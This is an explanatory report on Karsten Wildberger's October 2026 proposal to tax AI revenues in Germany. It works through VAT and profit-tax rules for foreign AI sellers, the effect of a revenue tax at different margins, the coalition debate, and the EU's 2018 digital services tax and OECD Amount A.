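# Karsten Wildberger's proposal to tax AI revenues and its German and European precedents

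## How states tax foreign companies that sell digital services

In October 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister and a member of the conservative CDU, argued that the state should tax the revenue companies earn with artificial intelligence in Germany and use the money to pay for changes in the labour market. He named no rate, tax base or timetable, and no bill exists. Precedents for the idea include the digital services taxes (DSTs) that several European states levy on the receipts very large groups earn from specified online services. Germany has debated such a tax for years without adopting one.

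Wildberger spoke of taxing revenue (*Umsatz*) rather than profit (*Gewinn*). "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he told the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*). This matters for companies that sell into Germany from abroad, because German profit taxes often do not reach them. German law does not define AI revenue, but the term roughly means money that a company receives for access to AI models or for products built on them. The payments themselves are ordinary, and following one shows how the existing taxes work.

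### One subscription and its taxes

Suppose a private customer in Germany pays €240 a year for an AI assistant sold by the Irish subsidiary of an American company, a common arrangement. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the direct provider of ChatGPT to EU users in February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names Ireland in a job advertisement as its primary billing entity for the EU.

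The first tax is value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that the seller collects at the rate of the customer's country and passes on to the state. At an illustrative rate of 20 percent, €40 of the €240 is VAT and €200 is the seller's revenue. The seller does not need a German office to collect VAT. Cole explains in *Taxing the Matchmakers* that a company can register once through the EU's One Stop Shop and file a single VAT return for its sales to consumers across the EU.

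When the customer is a business, it generally accounts for the VAT itself and deducts the same amount as input tax, so the treasury keeps nothing. (Banks, public bodies and others whose own services are exempt from VAT often cannot deduct it, and the treasury then keeps the tax.) The business also subtracts the €200 from its taxable profit as a cost. Business customers are important in this market. Sacra, an investor research firm, estimates that customers worth at least $100,000 a year provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. If the mix of customers in Germany is similar to the worldwide mix, the German treasury keeps little VAT from most of Anthropic's German revenue.

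Germany has two taxes on company profits that could apply to the remaining €200, the corporation tax and the trade tax, which goes to the municipalities. A foreign company owes them only if it has a permanent establishment in Germany, meaning a fixed place of business, such as an office, or a dependent agent who acts for the company there. Bilateral tax treaties contain this rule, and *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), traces its principle back to 1928. A company that runs its servers elsewhere and signs up German customers through a website normally has no such establishment.

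Having a German subsidiary does not by itself make a foreign group's subscription income taxable in Germany. The subsidiary pays German tax on its own profit, but the group can pay it on a "cost-plus" basis, in which the parent reimburses its expenses and adds a small markup. A local sales-support company with costs of €1 million and a markup of 8 percent would report €80,000 of profit however many subscriptions the group sold in Germany. Anthropic has a German entity, and its advertisement for a European tax lead lists cost-plus arrangements and permanent establishment risks among the matters the job covers.

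Ireland taxes the Irish subsidiary's profit, which may also be small. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a company with an average of 17 staff that acts as an agent in contracts with customers. Its income comes from its parent, which pays its costs plus a markup. Its accumulated profit rose by about €405,000 that year, and at year-end it owed €27.0 million in VAT, more than sixty times that increase. Most of what customers pay therefore counts as income elsewhere in the group, and the United States taxes any profit the group's American companies make.

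The OpenAI group lost $8.78 billion from its operations in 2024, so it had no overall profit to shift between countries. If the group becomes profitable under the current arrangement, little of that profit will arise in Ireland, and none of the subscription profit will be taxable in Germany unless the group has a permanent establishment there.

### Why governments turned to revenue

The permanent establishment rule was reasonable when a company needed premises in a country to win many customers there. Companies can now sell advertising, software and cloud computing (the rental of computing power over the internet) without local premises. Kim's *Digital Services Tax* presents the DST as a response by countries that have the customers but lose the tax revenue. The EU Tax Observatory (2023), which counted twelve countries with a DST in force at the time, puts more weight on profit shifting.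 Digital companies own mostly intangible assets, such as software and patents, so a group can place these in a low-tax country and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using them.

Profit shifting will become a concern for an AI developer with large losses only if it becomes profitable. The complaint about physical presence already applies, because it concerns which country may tax the company at all.

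In March 2018 the European Commission proposed changing the rule so that a large number of online customers would count as a presence. According to Tax Foundation Europe (2026), it meant the accompanying DST only as a stopgap until the new rule applied. If Germany treated a company as present on this basis, it would still have to decide how much of the company's worldwide profit to allocate to Germany. The usual method is based on staff, assets and risks in the country, and Hebous and colleagues point out that it may allocate little or no profit where a company has none of these.

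Countries negotiated a plan through the OECD, called "Pillar One", that included a formula for dividing taxing rights. Under this part of the plan, known as Amount A, the states where customers live could have taxed a share of the largest corporate groups' profits. In return, they would have withdrawn their DSTs. Amount A would have covered fewer than 100 groups and less than 2 percent of global profits, but it has stalled.

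A tax on revenue avoids the need to find an office or work out a profit. The state instead has to determine how much the company earned from the country's users, which is more manageable, though it can be hard for advertising. Governments also drafted these taxes to fall outside the tax treaties, whose limits apply to taxes on income.

### What a tax on revenue does to profit

Unlike a profit tax, a gross revenue tax applies to receipts and allows no deduction for costs, so a company can owe it even when it spends more than it earns. VAT is also based on the sale price, but a business can usually recover the VAT it pays on a service, which it cannot do with a digital services tax (DST) that the seller has included in the price.

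The effect on the seller depends on its profit margin. Let *R* be revenue and *m* the margin, so that profit is *mR*. A tax at rate *t* costs *tR*. As a share of profit it takes

*tR* / *mR* = *t* / *m*.

A 3 percent tax on the €200 of subscription revenue is €6 in every case, but the profit from which the seller has to pay it varies.

| Margin before the tax | Profit on €200 | Profit after the tax | Share of profit taken |
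|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €60 | €54 | 10% |
| 10% | €20 | €14 | 30% |
| 5% | €10 | €4 | 60% |
| 3% | €6 | €0 | 100% |
| −5% | −€10 | −€16 | no profit; the loss grows |

A DST with a low rate can thus be a heavier burden than an ordinary profit tax, and it is charged in addition to that tax. Where a country lets companies deduct the DST from taxable profit, the deduction offsets only part of it. Cole calculates that in France, where the profit tax is 25 percent, a euro of DST reduces a company's profit tax by at most 25 cents. A seller with no taxable profit in France saves nothing. The United States generally gives its companies no credit for DSTs against their American income tax.

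A DST can also tax the same money more than once as it passes along a chain of companies. In Cole's example, an online travel agency receives €200 and spends €45 of it on advertising from two other companies, one of which pays €15 to a social media platform. All four owe the 3 percent tax. Together they pay €7.80 on a combined profit of €19.75, or about 39 percent. Cole's publisher, the Tax Foundation, opposes DSTs, and the example depends on the thin profit margins Cole chose. Those margins are the main reason the tax takes such a large share of profit; repeated taxation of the same money accounts for only €1.80 of the €7.80. Still, an AI tax could also tax the same money repeatedly if it covered both the developer who sells access to a model and the software company that builds a product on it.

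Such a tax suits AI developers poorly because they spend so much of their revenue on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of a little over $11.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and an operating profit of $974 million, or about 8.5 percent of revenue. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But it also bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity and made an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Sacra's ratios imply that computing and infrastructure took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third.

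A 3 percent tax on all of that revenue would have cost about $345 million in the second quarter, some 35 percent of the operating profit. In the third quarter, when the profit had turned into a loss, the tax would have risen by almost half to about $509 million and nearly doubled that loss. A German tax would reach only the German part of the revenue, so the sums would be far smaller, but the proportions would hold if margins in Germany were similar.

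OpenAI's position in 2025 was more extreme. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its operating loss was 160 percent of revenue. A 3 percent tax would have raised that to 163 percent. This is a small increase, but OpenAI would still have had to pay some $390 million in cash without making a profit.

*OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (ProPakistani, 2026) lists $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, so OpenAI's sales more than covered the direct cost of making them. The company made its loss largely because it spent another $19.18 billion on research and development. A finance ministry can fairly argue for taxing something other than profit, because a state that waits for taxable profit collects nothing from the company's own income while the company builds a large business among its residents.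 A tax on revenue would still be uneven, since it would be a much lighter burden for a rival with the same German revenue and a 30 percent margin.

### Who bears the tax

All these figures assume that the company absorbs the tax and leaves its prices unchanged. But the company legally liable for a tax may pass the cost on to others, such as its customers. OpenAI Ireland, for example, was liable for the €27.0 million of VAT in its accounts, although VAT is designed on the assumption that customers bear it. For a tax on revenue, pass-through is the share of the tax that the liable company recovers from customers through higher prices.

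To pass a 3 percent tax on the German subscription fully to the customer and still keep €200, the seller must charge €200 / 0.97, or €206.19, before VAT. VAT applies to the higher price too, so at 20 percent the customer pays €247.42 instead of €240. The seller's profit is unchanged if no customers cancel. If the seller passes on only part of the tax, the share of profit it loses is roughly (1 − *p*) × *t* / *m*, where *p* is the share passed on, *t* is the tax rate and *m* is the profit margin. A company with a 10 percent margin that recovers half of a 3 percent tax loses about 15 percent of its profit, instead of the 30 percent it would lose by absorbing the whole tax.

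How much of the tax a seller can pass on depends on its competitors, how readily customers leave, and what one more sale costs. Hebous and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Kind and Schjelderup in which an advertising platform with negligible operating costs may not react to a DST at all. If extra users cost the platform nothing, it already charges the price that brings in the most revenue. That price also maximises the 97 percent left after a 3 percent tax, so the platform has no reason to change it and the owners bear the tax.

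That logic weakens when each sale adds to a company's costs. An AI developer that spends €1 on computing to answer a customer's requests needs €1.03 of revenue to cover it after a 3 percent tax. Some sales that were profitable before the tax would therefore lose money, which gives the company a reason to raise its price. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges per token, the unit of text or other data that a model processes, so what customers pay is closely tied to the computing they use. AI developers would therefore probably pass more of the tax on to customers than a platform with almost no running costs would, though this is an inference from theory. Even the result for platforms is fragile, as Hebous and colleagues note, and may not hold when platforms compete with each other. Economists have measured pass-through for some of Europe's existing DSTs but not for a tax on AI revenue,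 which Germany does not yet have.

Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that people ultimately bear the burden of a tax aimed at AI, whatever the law names as the taxpayer. Those people may be shareholders in the United States, as supporters of such a tax presumably intend. They may equally be German subscribers, or the customers of German companies that use AI. Such companies can reclaim the VAT on their AI bills, but not a tax built into the price. To the extent that prices rise, the tax does not reduce the foreign seller's profit and works as a narrow tax on the use of AI in Germany.

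## What Wildberger proposed in October 2026 and how the government responded

Wildberger made his proposal in a few sentences of an interview that Tagesspiegel published on 13 October 2026. He did not say who would bear the tax and gave few other details about how it would work. He began to back away from the proposal the same day, but it still divided his party. It also differed from what the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior coalition partner, had proposed in September.

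### The interview

According to *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern*, a report from the news agency dts published by Unternehmen-Heute, Wildberger was responding to Microsoft founder Bill Gates, who wants to tax robots and AI so that companies have less incentive to replace people with machines. Wildberger said the state must tax the high revenue from the technology, "and with the money we can finance the restructuring", meaning of the labour market. He ended with "das ist auch mein Ansatz", which can mean "that is my approach too" or that the tax is one part of his approach.

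The second meaning fits the rest of what he said. He wanted to pay for retraining out of both economic growth and taxes on AI business, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, which covers the same interview. Gates hopes his tax will lead companies to keep their staff, so it succeeds when they owe little, whereas Wildberger wants income for the state, so he needs AI sales to keep growing. A tax on revenue suits Wildberger's purpose better than Gates's, because it falls on every sale, whether the product replaces an employee or helps one.

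Wildberger expects AI to create more employment in the long run, "but in different jobs than today", and said people might find new work in the skilled trades and care. He said companies that grow with AI are currently adding jobs, but he would not guarantee that this will continue. His case for the tax therefore requires only that many people will have to change occupation and that someone must pay for their training, not that there will be mass unemployment.

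Wildberger also wants to reconsider the idea behind an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, though he no longer uses the term, which he considers loaded. In March he had said that such an income could be part of the answer to upheaval in the labour market. It would cost far more than retraining, which Wildberger linked to the AI tax. Paying €1,000 a month to each of Germany's roughly 83 million residents would cost about €1 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. The AI tax could not cover much of that. Even if it applied to Anthropic's worldwide revenue, a 3 percent tax would have raised only about half a billion dollars in the third quarter.

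Wildberger's second reason for the tax has less to do with jobs. He said that if growth and value creation arise in Germany, companies must pay taxes there too. Cornelißen considers this an old question about large platforms that has only a marginal connection with AI. The principle is also hard to apply when a German company buys access to a model built in California, because the customer is in Germany but most of the work took place elsewhere. A tax on German revenue would apply where the customer is, while a rule based on where companies create value could leave most of the income for the United States to tax, unless the law also treated German users as a source of value.

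Wildberger left open whether he would hold to a digital tax if US President Donald Trump threatened punitive tariffs. "Of course we also need a fair system globally," he said, but he was more concerned with how Germany could generate growth from AI itself.

### What he left open

A tax law has to settle the following points, on most of which Wildberger said little or nothing.

| Question | What Wildberger said | What remains open |
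|---|---|---|
| What the tax covers | "Extremely high revenue" from the technology | Whether this means only sales of AI, or also what companies earn by using it |
| Who owes it | Later the same day: a tax mainly on the tech giants is open to discussion | Model developers, software companies, cloud providers or users |
| Rate | Nothing | Any figure |
| Threshold | Nothing | Whether small or unprofitable sellers would pay |
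| Level | Companies should pay in Germany; the world needs a fair system | A German law, an EU law or an international agreement |
| Start | Later the same day: growth first | Any date, or any measure of sufficient growth |
| Use of the money | Retraining and new work, for example in trades and care | How much this would cost and how the state would reserve the money |

The widest gap is the first, which companies the tax would cover. An insurer that uses a model to process claims arguably earns its premiums with AI, although it sells no AI. If the tax covered such companies, it would reach much of the German economy. Wildberger's reference to "extremely high" revenue suggests that he meant companies that sell the technology, but his wording leaves this unclear.

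Whether European developers paid would depend on whether the tax had a threshold and how high it was. Cornelißen notes that in the same interview Wildberger praised the French developer Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs as capable European providers. A tax without a threshold would apply to both, while a high threshold could exempt them. Most of the companies still paying would then probably be American, which would worsen the dispute with Washington that Wildberger avoided discussing.

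Whether the tax could serve his purpose depends on its rate. If retraining one person costs €20,000, retraining 5,000 people a year would cost €100 million. To raise that much, a tax at an illustrative rate of 3 percent would need about €3.3 billion of taxable AI revenue in Germany each year. At 10 percent, also an illustrative rate, €1 billion would be enough if sales did not fall, but few sellers could absorb a tax that large without raising prices.

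### The retreat

dts published its first report at 6:00. Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) and ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) followed by 7:15. At 16:11, however, dts reported that Wildberger had told the broadcasters RTL and ntv, "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*.

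He now said that growth should come first and that this required no additional tax. Growth would bring the state more revenue, which it would need, "and the other thing we will discuss then". Asked whether the state should mainly tax the tech giants, he said this was a discussion "we can have". He sounded firmer at the employers' conference. "We have enough taxes," he said, according to a Handelsblatt report that Cornelißen cites, and he called the debate about his remark a "schwierige Verkürzung", roughly a troublesome oversimplification.

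He also argued against taxing AI now, asking, "How can we tax something whose value creation we ourselves do not master?" This is wrong about how taxes work, since a tax on sales requires only customers in the country, but it makes more sense as a statement of priorities. Wildberger said that Germany had already missed out on too much of the value created in platforms and payment systems, and that it lacked jobs and tax revenue as a result. A domestic AI industry would pay German wages and ordinary profit taxes, while a tax on imported AI would leave Germany dependent on foreign suppliers. osna.fm's *Prioritizing Local Tech Growth* reports that he took a similar line on digital taxation in separate remarks to the Funke newspapers. He favoured a "fair system" but said it was not his top personal priority, and he emphasised the chances of a German comeback against the American companies.

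On 13 October, Wildberger said that Germany had enough taxes and that he was not talking about new ones, but he did not rule out taxing AI later. On 24 November, *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026) reported that he regarded an AI tax as a long-term option and wanted companies to put AI to use first.

His explanation that others had cut his remark short is partly fair. He had spoken about growth in the interview, and the morning's headlines mentioned only the tax. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) likewise opened with his call to tax AI revenue and his plan for the money. But he had called for the tax himself, saying that "we must" tax this revenue, and dts quoted the whole sentence along with his remarks on growth. The headlines left out the order in which he wanted things to happen, and it is not clear that he had stated any such order for the tax before the afternoon. In the interview,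 growth and the tax appear as two sources of money for the same purpose.

The proposal is therefore best described as postponed. The postponement is weak, though, because he set no condition for returning to the tax, such as AI sales in Germany reaching a certain level or employment falling by a certain amount. Without such a condition, a tax that is meant to follow growth may never come, since a government can always argue that growth is still too fragile.

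The retreat also leaves his original problem unsolved. More growth normally brings in more tax, but how much depends on who earns the income. If German companies become more productive with AI, they pay German tax on their additional profits. If the gains go to foreign developers, Germany often doesn't tax them. If companies grow while employing fewer people, the state loses revenue from wages, which was the SPD's concern.

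### The SPD's paper on the welfare state

In September, before the interview, the SPD's parliamentary group had adopted a paper on work in the age of AI. "If machines take over more tasks, wage tax revenue may be lost," the group wrote, as quoted by Cornelißen. It concluded that the welfare state needed a broader financial base, with gradual contributions from all working people and from further sources of income and value creation. Including all working people concerns groups such as civil servants and many self-employed people, who are often outside the statutory insurance schemes, and would make sense even without AI. Drawing on further sources of income and value creation could reach the gains from automation, but the group named no instrument, rate or tax base for this.

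A single job illustrates the group's worry. German social insurance contributions come to about 42 percent of gross pay in 2026, by Cornelißen's figures, with employer and employee each paying roughly half. Contributions on a salary of €50,000 are thus about €21,000 a year. If the employer replaces the employee with an AI service costing €10,000, the insurance funds lose that €21,000 a year until the person finds comparable work, and the state also loses the income tax on the salary. The employer's profit rises by about €50,500. A profit tax rate of some 30 percent would raise about €15,000 from this, but that money would go to the federal, state and municipal budgets, not to the insurance funds.

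A 3 percent tax on the AI service would raise €300. Replacing the lost contributions would require a rate of 210 percent. This is an extreme case, because much AI spending replaces nobody, and the tax would also raise €300 from each €10,000 of that spending. Even so, a revenue tax at the rates other European countries charge could help pay for retraining but would replace little of the contributions lost if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

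Cornelißen would put a levy on a company's value creation, meaning its wages plus its profits, and charge more where profits are high relative to staff costs. Cornelißen considers the SPD's paper closer to this than Wildberger's idea is. In the example, the levy would reach the employer that saved the salary, whereas Wildberger's tax would reach the seller of the AI service. Cornelißen expects the levy to also tax the value that moves from, say, a law firm to the developers whose software replaces its clerks. But a developer with few employees and little taxable profit in Germany would owe almost nothing unless the law changed what counts as its German value creation.

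On 3 September the liberal FDP, which lost its seats in the Bundestag in 2025, rejected what it regarded as an SPD proposal for a new AI tax on companies. *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026) reports that the FDP argued the Social Democrats had misjudged "the dramatic situation in the country". The quoted passage of the SPD group's paper is much vaguer, pointing to new sources of money without committing the party to a tax on AI.

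The coalition's leaders had already decided in July to change the formula for dividing trade tax among municipalities in the case of data centres. When a company has sites in several municipalities, the tax is divided according to the wages it pays at each, so a data centre with few employees brings its municipality very little. As Cornelißen points out, the change moves existing revenue between municipalities and raises no new revenue.

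### Support and resistance in the government

Karin Prien, the federal minister for education and family affairs and a deputy leader of the CDU, revived the idea at the end of October. *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026), a dpa-AFX report of 29 October, quotes her reply to a question about taxing AI: "Of course. We have to arrive at new forms of taxation." She had told the magazine Stern that if value creation runs essentially through AI, the state must tax it, according to a forum post summarising a report by the public broadcaster's news service tagesschau (SecurityDog, 2026, *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins*). The debate around her remarks concerned expected job losses and the prospects of young people starting their careers.

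Prien's support matters because it came from the CDU's leadership after Wildberger had retreated. It did not make the proposal more precise, and supporters and opponents may have been arguing about different taxes. SecurityDog describes Prien as favouring a tax on revenue, but taxing value creation that runs through AI could equally mean taxing the profits of companies that use it. Sven Tritschler (2026), a deputy federal spokesman of the far-right AfD, attacked her plan as a tax on company profits in a press release of 3 November, whose headline accused her of wanting an AI tax instead of AI innovation.

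Katherina Reiche, the CDU economics minister, wants Germany to introduce AI before taxing it. Her position leaves a later tax possible and is close to what Wildberger has said since the afternoon of 13 October. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also of the CDU, has been rather critical of taxing AI, according to SecurityDog's summary. In the interview, Wildberger had claimed that Merz agreed the state must have the money before it can pay for the restructuring, and that this takes growth, but he did not say that Merz supported the tax.

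The SPD was more open. According to SecurityDog, its parliamentary group had called in September for fair taxation of the profits. Wildberger, a CDU minister, therefore has a possible partner in the coalition, though the two sides would first have to agree on whether to tax revenue, profits or value creation more broadly. The coalition has promised to examine a platform levy, but that money would go to the media sector, so the promise does not settle the matter.

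At the end of October the coalition had no concrete plans for an AI tax. In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper 2026), experts had warned the day after the interview that such a tax would miss the cause of the welfare state's problems and threaten small and medium-sized companies. On 21 November, Jirmann and Hauser (2026) were still arguing for and against it in *Debatte*, in the magazine Surplus. A bill would normally have to come from the Finance Ministry, which the 2025 coalition agreement assigned to the SPD, because that ministry, not Wildberger's digital ministry, is responsible for drafting federal tax law.

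## The European Commission's 2018 digital services tax and its successors

In March 2018 the European Commission drafted a complete law for taxing digital revenue, which the Finance Ministry could use as a model if the coalition asked it for a bill. The member states never adopted the draft, but it still shapes the debate. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders as President of the European Council, asked governments to resume negotiations on it.

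### The three taxed services

Profit taxes are supposed to apply where a company creates value, and the rules assume that this is where it has staff and premises. But a social network also depends on its users, who upload posts, attract other users and leave data that the company can use to sell advertising. The European Commission reasoned that if those users live in Germany, part of the value arises there even if the company has no German office. Its *Council Directive on the common system of a digital services tax* (2018) therefore covered only businesses that "would not be able to exist in their current form without user involvement".

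The first taxed service was advertising targeted at the users of a website or app. The company that placed the advertisement owed the tax, even if the website belonged to someone else. If an advertising network received €100 from a client and paid €70 of it to a newspaper for space on its site, the network owed tax on the €100 and the newspaper owed nothing on its €70. This rule prevented some of the repeated taxation that Cole criticises.

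The draft also covered "multi-sided digital interfaces", platforms where users can find and interact with each other, such as social networks and online marketplaces. The tax applied to what the platform earned, for example its commission, not to the price one user paid another for goods.

The last taxed service was selling data about users, provided the data came from their activity on websites or apps. Companies owed no tax for collecting such data, using it internally or sharing it for free. Data from sensors was also exempt.

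The Commission excluded several businesses similar to those it proposed to tax. An online shop selling its own goods was exempt because the value lies in the goods, and the website is only a means of communication. The platform category left out services whose sole or main purpose was to supply digital content, communication or payments. Video games were exempt even if players could compete online, because people come for the game itself. Messaging services were exempt because their users usually already know each other. Regulated trading venues, some crowdfunding services and sales between companies in the same group were also exempt.

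The exemption for digital content did not cover advertising. A streaming service would have owed tax on any targeted advertising it sold, but not on its subscriptions.

The theory only partly supports these distinctions. A streaming service also learns from what its viewers watch, and the Commission conceded that this was a matter of degree when it called the users' role in digital content "less clear". The tax also did not measure what users contributed, so two platforms with the same revenue would have paid the same amount even if one relied on its users far more than the other.

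### Thresholds, rate and expected yield

A company owed the tax only if its total annual worldwide revenue exceeded €750 million and its annual EU revenue from the three taxed services exceeded €50 million. If a company belonged to a group, the group's totals counted. The first threshold exempted start-ups, and the second exempted large companies with little digital business in Europe.

| Group | Worldwide revenue | Taxable EU revenue | Annual tax |
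|---|---|---|---|
| Young advertising company | €600 million | €300 million | none |
| Retailer with a small advertising business | €10 billion | €40 million | none |
| Online marketplace | €5 billion | €400 million | €12 million |

The tax would have applied regardless of a company's nationality, so a German marketplace above both thresholds would have owed it on its German revenue just as an American one would. Because the draft had no tax-free allowance, a large group whose taxable revenue rose from €50 million to €51 million would have gone from owing nothing to owing €1.53 million.

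The rate was 3 percent of revenue before costs, excluding VAT. The Commission chose it as a compromise between raising money and sparing companies with thin margins. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the European Parliament wanted the Commission to consider raising the rate to 5 percent, combined with a tax allowance. The Parliament had only a right to be consulted.

The Commission expected the 3 percent tax to raise about €5 billion a year across the EU, which implies about €167 billion of taxable revenue. Each country would have taxed the revenue linked to users on its territory and kept the proceeds, so Germany could have spent its share on retraining.

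The Commission expected every member state to let companies deduct the digital tax from their taxable profit, even when they had paid it elsewhere in the EU. Some of the cost would therefore have fallen on the budgets of countries that had not collected the tax. Ireland, whose main profit tax rate was 12.5 percent at the time, could have lost up to 12.5 cents in revenue for each euro of digital tax that an Irish company paid to Germany.

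### A taxable presence without an office

This tax was a stopgap for a permanent reform, which the European Commission proposed on the same day in *rules relating to the corporate taxation of a significant digital presence* (2018). A company would have counted as present in a member state if it exceeded any one of three limits there in a year. The tax news service Regfollower lists these as €7 million in revenue, 100,000 users or 3,000 business contracts for digital services. The seller in the earlier example, which earns €200 a year per subscriber after VAT, would have passed the revenue limit with just over 35,000 German subscribers. The proposal defined digital services more broadly than the temporary tax did and included software supplied over the internet, so it could have covered AI subscriptions.

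By default, the proposal would have divided the company's profit between countries using factors that could include research spending, the number of users and the data collected from them. This would have given Germany a share of the profit to tax even where the company had no local staff. But the tax applied to profit, so a company with losses would have owed nothing.

Tax treaties limited the proposal further. The European Commission explained that the new rule would have applied between member states even if they had not changed their treaties. Germany could therefore have taxed an Irish seller's profit. To tax an American seller's profit, however, Germany would first have had to amend its treaty with the United States. The Commission recommended that member states renegotiate such treaties and offered to help with exploratory talks, according to EUbusiness. For a group organised like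 OpenAI in 2024, Germany might have been able to tax a share of the small Irish profit but not, without a new treaty, the larger profit that the American companies may one day make.

The European Parliament approved the proposal with amendments by 439 votes to 58, with 81 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The vote did not bind the member states, and their finance ministers had already agreed to deal with the temporary tax first.

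### Why the member states could not agree

The digital services tax needed the consent of every member state because the Commission had based it on Article 113 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article requires a unanimous vote of the national governments in the Council to harmonise indirect taxes.

Germany had helped start the project. In September 2017 it joined France, Italy and Spain in calling for an "equalisation tax" on the turnover of digital companies in Europe. Olaf Scholz of the SPD, who became finance minister in March 2018, a week before the Commission published its draft, was more hesitant. He preferred an international agreement that included a minimum tax on corporate profits.

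Germany was cautious partly because it exports a great deal. If customers' countries gained broader rights to tax profits, they could tax some of the profits German carmakers earn there. Germany also had to consider the risk of American retaliation. Its hesitation weakened support for the tax, because France could hardly win over reluctant countries while the largest member state was looking for an alternative.

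At the finance ministers' meeting on 6 November 2018, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland remained firmly opposed to the tax. France and Germany had by then reduced their ambitions and agreed to wait for the outcome of OECD talks, which they expected in 2020, according to Tax Journal (2018).

On 4 December France and Germany proposed a smaller tax that would cover only advertising, excluding online marketplaces and sellers of user data. It would have started in 2021 if there was still no international agreement. Meijburg's *ECOFIN discusses new French-German proposal for an EU Digital Services Tax* reports that most of the ministers who spoke were willing to discuss the idea, but Estonia and Sweden clearly opposed it and Ireland had "strong principled concerns".

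Officials rewrote the draft anyway, and a note of 1 March 2019 published by EU Monitor describes a text limited to targeted digital advertising. Agence Europe reported that Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, by then counted 23 governments on his side. Ireland, Finland, Denmark and Sweden still opposed the tax, and some smaller countries doubted that it would raise enough to justify the cost of administering it.

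The compromise had made this second problem worse, because a narrower tax raises less money but needs much of the same administration. The compromise also did little to win over the four opponents, who objected to the tax in principle, according to a French official quoted by The Irish Times.

The ministers dropped the plan on 12 March 2019, as Reuters' *EU ditches digital tax plan, to work for global reform* (2019) reported. However, the Council of the European Union (2019) noted that the governments would seek a global solution by 2020, continue to examine the digital presence proposal, and could return to the tax if the OECD talks made no progress. Some countries, including France, went ahead with national taxes.

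### Amount A, the international replacement

In October 2021, the OECD talks led to an agreement among more than 130 countries and territories. The part meant to address the problem of digital companies was Amount A, the formula for sharing the largest groups' profits with their customers' countries. It covered groups in almost every industry, with exceptions such as mining and regulated financial services, whereas the Commission's tax depended on a list of digital services.

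A group came under the rules if its worldwide revenue exceeded €20 billion and its profit exceeded 10 percent of revenue. The customers' countries could then tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. If *R* is the group's revenue and *P* its profit, the amount they shared was

*A* = 0.25 × (*P* − 0.10 × *R*).

Suppose a group has €15 billion in profit on €50 billion in revenue, of which €4 billion, or 8 percent, comes from Germany. The first €5 billion of profit, equal to 10 percent of revenue, would have stayed under the old rules. A quarter of the remaining €10 billion, or €2.5 billion, would have been divided among countries according to their share of the group's revenue. Germany could have taxed 8 percent of that, or €200 million, and collected €60 million at a profit tax rate of 30 percent. Countries that tax the same profit today would have had to give relief so that the group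 did not pay twice.

The result depends heavily on the profit margin, as the table shows for the same group at other levels of profit. For comparison, the last column gives a 3 percent tax on all of the group's German revenue.

| Profit margin | Amount A, worldwide | Profit taxable in Germany | German tax at 30% | 3% tax on German revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €120 million |
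| 20% | €1.25 billion | €100 million | €30 million | €120 million |
| 30% | €2.5 billion | €200 million | €60 million | €120 million |
| 50% | €5 billion | €400 million | €120 million | €120 million |

With a German tax rate of 30 percent, Amount A would raise as much as a 3 percent revenue tax only at a profit margin of 50 percent. Very few groups of this size are that profitable. The gap would be smaller for groups whose revenue is only partly digital, because a digital services tax would not apply to their other revenue.

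Amount A would have covered AI subscriptions sold by Microsoft or Google, whose groups are far above both the revenue and profitability limits. It would have raised nothing from Anthropic so far. Anthropic had revenue of about $28 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, which exceeds the €20 billion limit, but its operating profit over those two quarters was about 1.4 percent of revenue, below the profitability limit. OpenAI was below the revenue limit in 2025 and made a loss.

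The agreement needed a treaty to take effect. The OECD published the text in October 2023. It required ratification by at least 30 states that together were home to at least 60 percent of the affected groups' parent companies. So many of those companies are American that the treaty could not realistically enter into force without the United States, where two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it.

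The negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing the treaty, partly because they still disagreed about a separate part of the plan. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. Amount A cannot work as planned without American ratification, and the condition the Council recorded in 2019, a lack of progress at the OECD, is now met.

### From national revenue to EU revenue

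The EU had meanwhile found another reason to tax digital companies. In July 2020 its leaders agreed to borrow up to €750 billion for the pandemic recovery, and the EU needed income to repay the part it would hand out as grants. The leaders asked the Commission to propose a digital levy that would start by 2023 at the latest, with the proceeds going to the EU budget.

The Commission never published that proposal. It suspended work in July 2021, days after G20 finance ministers had backed the OECD plan, to avoid endangering the international agreement. In December 2021 it suggested that member states instead pay the EU 15 percent of the profits that Amount A assigned to them. In the example above, Germany would have passed on €30 million of its €60 million in tax. When Amount A stalled, this source of income disappeared as well.

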